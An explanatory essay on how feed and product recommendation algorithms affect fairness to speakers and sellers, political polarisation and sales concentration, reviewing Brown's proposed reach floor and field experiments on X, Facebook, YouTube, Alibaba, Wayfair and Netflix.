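Étienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, argues that speech is of little use to people who want to influence politics if nobody hears it. Brown adopts Niko Kolodny's principle that democracy requires an equal opportunity for political influence. On this view, equal votes are not enough if some citizens can use wealth or free time to sway how others vote. Reach is a similar resource, and because attention is scarce, people with large audiences can drown out others. Platforms distribute reach according to money, followers, spare time and their owners' decisions, so they deny many citizens an equal opportunity for influence even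 if they censor no one. Brown thinks this also wrongs people who never post, just as it would be wrong to reduce the voting power of people who rarely vote.

In Brown's ideal, two people have the same chance of attention if they are equally keen to be heard and audiences would find their views equally worth hearing. No platform can measure this, so he proposes a principle of charity, under which we should not assume that speakers who get little attention deserve so little. Some people whom nobody wants to hear would also benefit, but Brown considers that the smaller risk.

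Brown proposes a recommendation floor. In his example, the typical user's political posts get fewer than 500 views in total per week. The platform would guarantee every verified human user 500 views for each of up to ten political posts a week, or 5,000 in all. It would show the posts to people likely to be interested, so a post in favour of bike lanes in Tokyo would go to Tokyo residents who follow local politics. Posts that break the platform's rules would not qualify. Brown also discusses a ceiling on the reach of the most popular speakers but does not defend it, partly because it could stop a video of police brutality from spreading.

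As evidence of inequality, Brown cites research showing that the top 20 per cent of Twitter users had more than 96 per cent of all followers. That figure is weak evidence about recommenders, since popular accounts would dominate a chronological feed as well. Efstratiou and colleagues' data from February 2023 are more relevant. They found that exposure was about twice as concentrated in the ranked feed as in the chronological one, though Musk's account probably caused much of the difference.

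### Objections to a floor

One objection is that nobody is owed an audience. Arc Digital's *Are Algorithms Incompatible With Free Speech?* argues that a society can be firmly committed to free speech even if some people reach far more listeners than others, and that a platform has no duty to promote anyone's posts. Brown's 2026 argument is compatible with the first point because it rests on political equality, but it conflicts with the second. In an earlier talk, Brown (2024) went further and claimed that users have a moral right to an equal opportunity to reach others. Someone who thinks democracy requires equal votes and freedom from censorship, but not an equal hearing, will reject both of Brown's arguments.

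Defenders of property rights add that platforms are private and may exclude or demote whomever they like, as a shopping mall owner may. Brown replies that a place's function matters as well as its ownership, so a café owner has less freedom to turn people away than a homeowner. Brown argues that the largest platforms now serve as public squares, and that sending a speaker to a smaller site is like moving them from the main square to a deserted park.

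American law may protect platforms' ranking less than they have claimed. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that ranking by predicted engagement is not editorial judgment, according to PPC Land's *Acemoglu says removing algorithmic feeds would break TikTok's business*. The ruling was preliminary and came in a dispute over California's rules on designing services for children, so it does not establish that a government could require platforms to give political speech a minimum amount of exposure.

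Listeners also have interests at stake, and *Pluralism and Listeners' Choices Online*, a law review article, argues that courts and scholars have paid too little attention to them. Brown answers that users could still scroll past unwanted posts, block the people who post them and follow whomever they like. He also doubts that current feeds respect users' choices very well.

The number of guaranteed posts in users' feeds would depend on how many people use the guarantee. Each person who uses it fully needs 5,000 views a week from other users. If 1 per cent of users used it fully, the average user would see 50 guaranteed posts a week, or about seven a day. At 10 per cent, it would be 500 a week, or about 71 a day, which could fill much of a feed. Some of these posts would have appeared anyway, but the promise of an audience would also encourage more people to post. Brown's numbers are illustrative,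 and a platform could guarantee fewer views, but this would provide less of the equality that justifies the policy.

Influencers and platforms might also lose income. Brown thinks democratic aims can justify that loss, just as public health can justify warning labels on cigarettes.

A floor would do little to narrow the gap between left and right that the audits measured, because prominent politicians and influencers already reach far more than 500 people and would keep their extra reach. The gap might even grow if one side's supporters posted more.

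However, a published floor on views would be easier for outsiders to check than most promises about fairness. The Blog of the APA's *The democratic perils of hidden moderation* (2025) points out that when platforms demote posts secretly, the public can't easily tell whether political speakers get a fair chance. Speakers could compare their own view counts with the published floor, provided that the platform counted honestly.

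## Does unequal political exposure narrow or polarise opinion?

The audits of X and TikTok measured only what appears in a feed, but several large field experiments have tried to measure how feeds affect the people who read them. On X, the recommended feed moved some users' opinions to the right, and hostile posts made users feel colder towards the other party. On Facebook and Instagram, big changes to the feed had no measurable effect on political attitudes. There is little evidence that recommenders in general polarise voters.

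### Four outcomes that people call polarisation

Exposure can narrow, so that users see fewer political views. Opinions can shift in one direction, as when voters of every party become a little more conservative, or they can move further apart. Affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, can also grow.

Suppose left-wing voters average 30 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), and right-wing voters average 70. If a feed moves everyone up by 5 points, opinions shift but the gap stays at 40. If it moves only the right-wing voters up by 5 points, the gap grows to 45. In both cases, the two groups may like or dislike each other as much as they did before.

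An audit of feeds can detect narrower exposure. The other three outcomes require asking people what they think.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to use either its algorithmic or its chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The experiment therefore tested both switching the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and switching it off for people who had.

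Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts from news organisations appeared 58.1 per cent less often in the algorithmic feed, where they made up about 11 per cent of posts, compared with 27 per cent in the chronological feed. Posts from political activists appeared 27.4 per cent more often. The algorithm increased conservative posts by 19.9 per cent and liberal posts by 3.1 per cent.

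At the end, participants answered questions about policy and current events, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The table shows three of the results. The first column is the average share of participants' policy priorities that were typically Republican, such as immigration and crime.

| Feed before and during the study | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Negative about President Zelensky |
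|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic throughout | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on raised all three figures by roughly 5 to 7 points. Across all questions on policy and current events, it moved attitudes 0.12 standard deviations to the right, enough to take someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on these attitudes. Neither change had a significant effect on affective polarisation or on which party people identified with.

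The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If that is right, the algorithm also widened the gap between the parties' opinions, as in the example where only right-wing voters moved. However, Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

The algorithm did not clearly narrow what people saw. Conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 5.4 per cent in their chronological ones, so the algorithm gave Democrats slightly more contact with the other side. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share was 54.2 per cent in algorithmic feeds and 52.4 per cent in chronological ones. However, the algorithm gave activists a bigger boost when they were on the user's own side.

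### Why switching it off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A user who is shown a conservative activist's posts by the algorithm may follow that activist, whose posts then also appear in the user's chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off stops new recommendations, but the user still follows the accounts it has already introduced.

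The data on followed accounts support this. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. Switching did not make people more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. If those who switched went back to the chronological feed, they would see 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never left it. This last result comes from the 599 people who ran the extension at the end, only some of whom had started on the chronological feed.

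The table also fits the explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along, as we would expect if the long-term users had gone through the same change earlier.

Random assignment makes each of the two results credible by itself, but it did not determine which feed participants were using before the study. People who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a degree, and were more likely to use X for hard news. Adjusting for differences like these did not remove the asymmetry. But people who deliberately turn an algorithm off may want more control than other users, and may react differently when it comes back on. The other group probably included many people who had never chosen a feed, since the algorithmic one was X's default. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely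 to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46 per cent of Americans prefer chronological feeds and only 26 per cent prefer algorithmic ones.

Randomly assigning people to a feed when they first joined would avoid this problem. Twitter's own experiment came close to this design, but the published study of it measured politicians' reach, not users' opinions.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Earlier experiments suggested that feed algorithms have no political effect. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 American election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uvincil posts and more content from moderate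 friends. But the switch did not significantly change affective polarisation, how far apart people were on political issues, or what they knew about politics.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied echo chambers, where people mostly hear from their own side. The median American user got 50.4 per cent of their Facebook content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 per cent from those on the other side. Only about one user in five got more than 75 per cent from like-minded sources, so most people's exposure favoured their own side but was not limited to it.

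The researchers then demoted like-minded sources for some of 23,377 volunteers, again for three months. These sources' share of the feed fell to 36.2 per cent, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. Neutral sources filled more of the space than opposing ones. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) also reports a null result, from an experiment that cut content from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70 per cent. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), the experiment covered more than 15,000 users, and even those who had previously seen the most misinformation showed no change.

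Gauthier and colleagues think their mechanism helps explain the result of Guess and colleagues, because Facebook users who moved to a chronological feed kept the friends and pages they already had, including any that the algorithm had suggested. Experiments in which people left Facebook, and so lost contact with those accounts, fit this explanation. One in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another in 2020 reduced reported votes for Trump, though that effect fell short of the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

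The mechanism explains Nyhan and colleagues' findings less well. They demoted friends, pages and groups that users were already connected to, so old connections could not have kept up the flow of like-minded posts, yet attitudes did not change.

Another possible reason is that Facebook contained little politics to begin with. Political content made up 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw, whereas about half of the posts in the X feeds were political. Slightly more than half of the political content on Facebook came from like-minded sources, so cutting that like-minded political content by a third would remove only about one post in a hundred from a typical feed.

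The results from the two companies' platforms also differ less than they seem to. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of that size or larger, but not slightly smaller ones.

### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested two popular theories about YouTube. In a filter bubble, the system mostly recommends videos from the side a user already favours. In a rabbit hole, the recommendations also become more extreme over time. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans in total.

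In the first three experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next one from four recommendations, and could watch up to five videos. The researchers altered the mix of recommendations from YouTube. A slanted version offered three videos on the same side as the last one and one on the opposite side, while a balanced version offered two of each.

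The slanted version changed which videos people chose but rarely changed their opinions. Compared with the balanced version, it raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share among conservatives by 12 points. The largest significant effect on policy opinions was 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, among moderates whose first video had argued against raising the minimum wage.

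In the fourth experiment, some people watched a series of increasingly extreme videos and others watched a series that stayed equally extreme throughout. Which series they watched made no detectable difference to their opinions. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's own recommendations after an extreme video were, if anything, slightly more moderate, so the increasingly extreme series they tested may be uncommon.

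Moderates who began with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. The method could therefore detect persuasion.

These experiments provide little evidence about long-term use, because participants watched for only 23 minutes on average. The experiments also left out personalisation based on a user's history. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a small, susceptible group could react differently without showing up in their results.

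### Hostile posts and cold feelings

The experiments so far mostly varied which side or which sources people saw. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead varied the hostility of the posts. *Science* published the study in 2025 under another title.

During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of participants' feeds before the researchers altered the feeds.

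For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra hostile posts to other participants' feeds. People who saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw 23 per cent more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than their control group did. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each effect matches at least three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The size of both effects is uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

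It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

Gauthier and colleagues, who also studied X, found no effect on affective polarisation. The two results are compatible, because Piccardi and colleagues sharply changed how many hostile posts people saw, while Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that differed in many ways, including how much entertainment they contained. Hostile posts can affect feelings even if X's algorithm did not add enough of them in 2023 to have a measurable effect. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts. Political posts in general attracted more engagement than non-political ones, so an algorithm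 that ranks by engagement may promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes political posts.

A feed might also change how hostile people think others are. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), led by William Brady, tested this on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The feed that ranked posts by engagement increased moral outrage and political content, and made users worse at judging what was normal on the platform. The study's main outcomes included how much participants thought each party disliked the other. This is different from affective polarisation, because people can overestimate the other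 side's hostility without becoming more hostile themselves.

### Whom people follow

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, found that a recommender's choice of which providers to favour makes a difference to public opinion. From August to December 2024, they encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Some participants got progressive creators who mostly covered politics. Others got progressive creators who mostly covered subjects such as food or fashion and occasionally mentioned political issues. A comparison group got creators who avoided politics, and further groups got no creators. The study had 4,716 participants.

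The main results come from participants who could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos. They watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator. Around the election, those who followed either kind of progressive creator held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of those who followed non-political ones. The share of their donations that went to liberal causes was also around 10 percentage points higher, and it was higher than among people who had followed no assigned creators too. They were not more likely to vote or protest.

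Part of the gap in policy views arose because the people who followed non-political creators moved to the right. Chmel and colleagues suggest that these mostly liberal young people were spending more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well there.

Creators who seldom mentioned politics changed participants' policy views about as much as creators who mentioned it constantly, so each political video by the first group probably had a larger effect. Participants also trusted the creators who seldom mentioned politics more. An audit that counts only politicians, activists and news outlets would miss these providers.

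The effects seem to have been larger among people who did not already agree with the creators. Persuading these people brings opinions closer together, even though it benefits one side. Greater exposure for progressive creators could therefore be unfair to conservative ones and still make voters' opinions less polarised.

The experiment does not show how often a recommender has this effect, since participants were paid to watch and all the political creators were progressive. It may also understate the influence of creators people choose for themselves, because viewers probably feel closer to them.

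### Changes in what people post

In all of these experiments, the treatment and control groups saw different selections from the same supply of content. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this design misses a second effect, in which people who post learn which messages the ranking spreads and gradually change the supply for everyone.

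Suppose 10 per cent of political posts on a platform are hostile before it begins to rank by engagement. Over two years, people notice that hostile posts do well, and the share rises to 20 per cent. Researchers then randomly assign users to a chronological feed, where 20 per cent of political posts are hostile, or a ranked feed, where 22 per cent are. Their experiment measures the effect of this difference of 2 percentage points, although ranking has added 12 points to the hostile share in the ranked feed and 10 points to the share in the chronological feed.

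This would explain how experiments could find nothing even if ranking had done serious damage, but it is not evidence that the damage occurred. Some creators believe that algorithms reward provocation and adjust their work accordingly. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio) also presents a theoretical model in which users' behaviour and the ranking reinforce each other, and giving more weight to likes and shares increases misinformation. Measuring the effect on supply would require comparing whole platforms, or one platform before and after a change in its ranking. Elections, news events and changes in who uses the platform would make either comparison hard to interpret.

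### Fairness to providers and effects on voters

The X experiment shows that a feed can be unfair to providers without increasing affective polarisation. News organisations supplied about 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed because users had chosen to follow them. Cutting their share to 11 per cent looks unfair if exposure should match past choices, although a chronological feed favours outlets that post often. The cut affected left and right similarly, with each losing more than half of its share. Liberal outlets fell from 8.5 to 3.7 per cent of posts and conservative ones from 3.2 to 1.3 per cent.

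A feed can also polarise users while treating providers equally. Suppose a platform gives the same total exposure to 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing politicians. It could show every user a mixture, or show each user only politicians from their own side. It could pick each politician's calmest posts or their most hostile ones. All of these feeds satisfy the equal-shares rule. The experiments on Facebook and the YouTube-style site suggest that showing users only their own side would have little effect on their opinions, at least in the short term. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues suggests that picking the hostile posts would make people like the other party less.

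A remedy for polarisation may create unfairness between providers. Chenyan Jia, who worked on that experiment, told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything", and explained that removing posts could raise concerns about censorship. But participants whose feeds demoted hostile posts saw 91 per cent fewer of them, so for the people who wrote those posts, the result was close to removal. If one party's politicians wrote more of them, that party would lose more exposure. Whether this would be unfair depends on whether one thinks hostile posts deserve the same exposure as others.

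The clearest connection between exposure and opinion is the shift to the right on X, but it is uncertain whether unequal treatment of providers caused it. The algorithm showed fewer news reports, more activists and more conservative posts at the same time, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these changes. Restoring news organisations' exposure might therefore be fairer to them without reversing the shift.

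An experiment could test this by changing only the providers' shares of exposure and then surveying users. A 2026 trial in the AEA RCT Registry does the first part by comparing ways of ranking news posts. Its main outcomes include how unequally posts of similar quality are seen and how far a few outlets dominate, but not users' political opinions.

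## Do recommendations shift sales towards established sellers?

Online shops and streaming services have run large experiments on how recommendations affect sales, and the results depend on what the recommendations replace. At one large retailer, recommendations made sales more concentrated than they were without any. At Alibaba and Wayfair, personalised recommendations gave small sellers more exposure than showing everyone the same popular products did. A platform that simply switches off personalisation is therefore likely to hurt small sellers.

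### Two opposed predictions

Optimists predict that recommenders will help obscure products by lowering search costs, the time and effort it takes a buyer to find a suitable product. Someone who can look at only a few dozen of a shop's million products will tend to pick something they have already heard of. A recommender can show an obscure product to the few people who would like it. Chris Anderson popularised this view in his 2006 book *The Long Tail*, where he predicted that recommenders would mainly move people from hits to niches.

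The pessimistic prediction is about data. Because of the cold-start problem, collaborative filtering tends to recommend products that already have long sales records.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) tried to reconcile the two views in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, arguing that recommenders can lead buyers to products that are new to them while leading many buyers to the same ones.

### More variety for each buyer, less for the market

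Suppose four readers buy two novels each. Without recommendations, each reader buys two by their favourite author. With recommendations, each swaps one of these for a novel by an author the shop suggests.

| Reader | Authors bought without recommendations | Authors bought with recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | A, A | A, B |
| Reader 2 | B, B | B, A |
| Reader 3 | C, C | C, A |
| Reader 4 | D, D | D, A |

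Each of the four readers now reads two authors instead of one, so the shop has broadened everyone's reading. But A's sales have doubled from two to four, B still sells two, and C and D have each dropped from two to one.

The Gini coefficient from the Amazon and Last.fm simulations, also called the Gini index, can measure this change. Sort the authors from lowest sales to highest, and let *L(u)* be the share of all sales that goes to the lowest-selling fraction *u* of them. The index is

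$$G=2\int_0^1 \big(u-L(u)\big)\,du$$

Without recommendations, all four authors sell the same number of books, so *L(u)* equals *u* everywhere and the index is 0. With recommendations, the lowest-selling half (C and D) makes only a quarter of the sales, and the index is 0.31. If A had sold all eight books, the index would be 0.75, the highest possible value with four authors. With thousands of products, the maximum is close to 1.

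The index does not measure who is at the top or how many books are sold in total, and both matter to small sellers. It would still be 0.31 if an unknown author had taken A's place. It would also be 0.31 if recommendations had made everyone buy twice as many books in the same proportions, even though C and D would then have sold two each, as many as before.

### How an early lead can last

Fleder and Hosanagar's model has two products, white and black, and buyers who arrive one after another. Without advice, each buyer picks white with probability *p*. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, or tosses a coin if they are level, and each buyer follows the recommendation with probability *r*. The chance that the next buyer picks white is then

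$$P(\text{white})=\begin{cases}p(1-r)+r & \text{if white is ahead}\\ p(1-r) & \text{if black is ahead}\end{cases}$$

If *p* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.5, white would get about 60 per cent of sales without recommendations. With recommendations, white ends up with about 80 per cent if it takes a lasting lead and about 30 per cent if black does. Both outcomes are more concentrated than a 60–40 split. Black comes out ahead about 38 per cent of the time purely because of luck in the early sales, even though fewer people would choose it for themselves.

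If only 30 per cent of buyers follow recommendations and black keeps a lasting lead, sales split 58–42 in black's favour. This is slightly more even than 60–40, so the Gini index falls, even though more people buy the product that is less popular on its own merits. Lower concentration is therefore not always better for buyers.

Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated shops with many products and realistic recommenders. Some common designs made sales more concentrated, and giving popular items less weight did not always prevent this. But they noted that a recommender can make sales less concentrated if it replaces a bestseller list, which favours popular products even more.

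In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), simulated shoppers each bought a wider range of items when they followed recommendations more often, but the market as a whole became more concentrated.

### A retailer with and without recommendations

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) tested the prediction on real shoppers. For two weeks in August 2013, the Canadian website of a large North American retailer showed about one in ten visitors a panel of products that other viewers of the same item had also viewed. Another one in ten saw a similar panel based on purchases, and the rest saw no panel. The experiment covered 1.1 million visitors and 82,290 products in 16 categories.

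Within each category, Lee and Hosanagar calculated the Gini index across narrow product types, such as speakers or desktop computers. The table gives the results for purchases in six of the categories.

| Category | No recommendations | "Also viewed" panel | "Also purchased" panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home and pets | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Outdoor living | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Toys | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
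| Grocery | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Films, music and books | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Clothing | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The panel based on purchases raised the index in 15 of the 16 categories, with statistically significant increases in seven. The panel based on views raised it in 12, with significant increases in four, and none of the decreases was significant. Only about 2,000 people in each of these two groups bought anything, so the figures for single categories are rough. When Lee and Hosanagar compared individual products instead of product types, sales became significantly more concentrated in every category.

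Recommendations did not consistently change the variety that each shopper bought. With films, as in the example of the four readers, individual shoppers bought from a wider range of genres, yet the top genre's share of sales was 11 percentage points higher with the purchase-based panel than without recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar explain that similar shoppers explored the same things.

Less popular product types still sold more than without recommendations, because total sales grew. Buyers who saw the purchase-based panel bought about 5 per cent more items each. For example, a niche product with 20 of a shop's 1,000 sales would still make slightly more than 20 sales if the total grew to 1,050 and the product's share fell from 2 to 1.95 per cent. The owner of a small brand might be satisfied with this, unless a rival uses its larger gains to cut prices or buy advertising.

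The experiment is good evidence that a standard recommender can make sales more concentrated than they would be without one. It is weaker evidence about established sellers, because Lee and Hosanagar sorted sales by product, not by the size of the firm behind it. The experiment also used a basic algorithm from 2001.

### Removing personal data at Alibaba

A platform that drops personalised recommendations will probably show something else in their place, such as a bestseller list. Suppose small sellers would make 30 per cent of sales with no recommendations, 25 per cent with personalised ones and 15 per cent with a bestseller list. Personalisation would then lower their share compared with no recommendations but raise it compared with the list.

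*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, reports an experiment on 555,800 customers of Alibaba, China's largest online retailer. In the summer of 2019, the company stopped using personal data in the homepage recommendations of a random group of these customers. For them, the algorithm used data about products and sellers but not about the customer's age, sex or past clicks, so it recommended popular products instead of tailoring its choices to each person.

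The number of different products on the homepage fell from 4 million to about 280,000, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun works. In *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, a study of the same experiment, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that the top 1,000 products received almost 90 per cent of views, with a Gini index of about 0.97. Customers clicked on 1.1 per cent of the products they saw, compared with 4.5 per cent in the personalised group.

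Small and medium-sized sellers lost 54 per cent of their views and 90 per cent of their sales by value. Leading sellers lost 27 per cent of their views and 79 per cent of their sales. Total sales fell by 81 per cent, so if these two groups include every seller, the smaller sellers' share of sales fell from roughly a fifth to a tenth.

Some summaries of the experiment are misleading about the large sellers. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) states that the change did not affect them significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a 79 per cent drop in sales. An abstract in Harvard Business Review (2024) states that they received more exposure. Only their share of exposure rose, because their views fell by less than total views did.

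Most of the products that replaced the personalised ones were things almost anyone might buy. Yuan and colleagues found that customers saw about four times as many products from the grocery and furniture categories, which included garbage bags and pillows, and about 90 per cent fewer from categories such as clothing. Some small sellers may therefore have lost exposure because of what they sold rather than their size, and a small maker of garbage bags might even have gained exposure.

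The homepage figures also overstate the total loss. Yuan and colleagues found that extra purchases through search made up for about 53 per cent of the sales value lost on the homepage. When customers saw fewer products from categories they liked, they typed longer and more specific searches, which may have led some of them back to niche sellers.

The experiment lasted only seven hours, so customers had no time to form new habits, sellers had no time to respond, and a feedback loop had little time to develop. It shows that small sellers can lose a lot of sales on the day a platform drops personalisation, but not how they would do a year later.

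### Two years at Wayfair

A much longer experiment also found that personalisation helped small sellers. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, studied Wayfair, an American online marketplace for furniture and home goods, where Zuber worked. From January 2020 to December 2021, Wayfair's product-category pages, such as the one for dining chairs, showed personalised rankings to some of 9 million shoppers and bestseller rankings to the rest.

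Products from smaller and more niche sellers were 15 per cent more likely to appear at the top of the personalised pages. A product with a 20 per cent chance of a top place under the bestseller ranking, for example, would have a 23 per cent chance under the personalised one. Shoppers also seem to have got products that suited them better. They were 10 per cent less likely to return what they bought and 2.3 per cent more likely to buy again from the same category.

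Privacy rules usually leave a platform with some personal data, so Korganbekova and Zuber also simulated a partial loss. Apple's Safari browser may delete a shopper's browsing history after seven days of inactivity. To mimic this, they retrained Wayfair's algorithm on only the latest seven days of each shopper's data, then used a model of shopping behaviour to predict purchases. With less data, the algorithm recommended popular products more often. Smaller sellers' revenue fell by 5.6 per cent in the simulation, while larger sellers were relatively unaffected.

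Korganbekova and Zuber propose a way to recover up to 73 per cent of small sellers' lost revenue. Wayfair would guess which account a device belongs to from its internet address and the shopper's behaviour. But this would partly undo the privacy protection that caused the loss, and shoppers who did not want to be tracked might well object.

### Better algorithms at Netflix

Platforms can also replace one personalised algorithm with a better one. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the algorithm Netflix was using at the start, while the other got each improvement as the company released it. All the researchers worked at Netflix.

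They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

$$\text{HHI}=\sum_j s_j^2$$

In the four-author example, the index rises from 0.25 without recommendations to 0.34 with them. At Netflix, the improvements lowered the index by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and by 1.2 per cent for what people played. Viewing hours also rose by 0.37 per cent. These changes are small, but they come from only two months of routine updates.

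Most of the share that the top 5 per cent of titles lost went to the next 45 per cent, which Aridor and colleagues call the middle of the market. The least popular half gained almost nothing. In their explanation, a recommender defaults to hits when it has too little data to predict what a viewer would like, and a better algorithm needs less data to make that prediction. Hits already reach the people who want them. Titles in the middle have enough viewers for the algorithm to learn from and enough potential viewers for better matching to make a difference, while the least popular titles have too few of both.

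*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much the same team, used a model of viewers' choices to compare larger changes. It estimated that recommending the most popular titles to everyone would cut engagement by 12 per cent and make viewing much less diverse. Returning to the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would cut engagement by 4 per cent and also reduce diversity. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16 per cent but make viewing only slightly more diverse than it is now. If the model is right, Netflix's recommender now adds little concentration beyond what viewers' own tastes produce.

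These results are compatible with Lee and Hosanagar's. The retailer compared using a basic recommendation algorithm with showing no recommendations, while the Netflix experiment compared a modern algorithm with a slightly older one. Netflix has about 7,000 titles in the United States, whereas Alibaba has two billion product listings, so a far larger proportion of Alibaba's products may have too little data for better algorithms to help.

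## What happens to new businesses that are not recommended?

The experiments at Alibaba, Wayfair and Netflix measured how customers were divided among sellers and titles already on the platforms. A new business may close before customers find it. Early exposure helps newcomers a little on the shopping site AliExpress and a lot on Spotify. But the claim that good newcomers give up without that exposure rests mostly on models, because researchers have rarely followed providers who lost exposure or never had any.

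### The odds for a new seller

*Entry and Advertising on Digital Platforms* (Jin and Sun, 2025) uses internal records from a leading Chinese e-commerce platform to follow sellers for a year after they registered. The table shows how many of every 10,000 sellers reached each stage.

| Stage | Registered in 2015 | Registered in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Had any visitors | 3,246 | 5,069 |
| Had 100 or more visitors a month | 2,791 | 2,280 |
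| Sold anything | 1,940 | 1,525 |
| Established after one month | 87 | 62 |
| Established after twelve months | 59 | 43 |

"Established" here means in the top 10 per cent of all sellers by monthly revenue, which required sales of only about 1,000 yuan a month. Over the four years, more newcomers received some attention from the platform, but fewer received a substantial amount.

The table does not show that a lack of visitors caused the failures, since some sellers may have offered poor products or never listed any. Jin and Sun's evidence from shoppers' searches is more informative. Shoppers who clicked on products from both a new and an established seller were more likely to buy from the new one. Buyers also returned fewer of the new sellers' products and bought from them again more often. Across nearly identical searches, a purchase was 3 per cent more likely when the clicked products included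 a new seller's in place of an established one's. Jin and Sun conclude that the platform showed new sellers too little.

However, new sellers appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of these sets of clicked products. The few who appeared may have been much better than the newcomers nobody saw, so showing all newcomers more often might work less well. In addition, almost all of the new sellers' traffic came from search, not from personalised recommendations, although a search ranking can disadvantage newcomers in the same way.

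### One order for an unknown seller

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Search and Information Frictions on Global E-Commerce Platforms*, directly tested how a little early success affects a small seller. They studied children's T-shirts on AliExpress, an Alibaba-owned site where mostly Chinese retailers sell to buyers abroad. Of 10,089 listings, more than a third had never sold anything, while the best-selling one had 10,517 orders.

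Several sellers often offer the same design, which allows a fair comparison between them. Bai and colleagues bought shirts and had a children's clothing shop in North Carolina grade them for qualities such as durability and neat seams. They also scored each seller's shipping and replies to questions. For 45 per cent of the designs, the bestselling listing had a lower overall score than the average small listing. The bestseller had the lowest price for only 14 per cent of designs, so low prices don't explain most of the bestsellers' success either.

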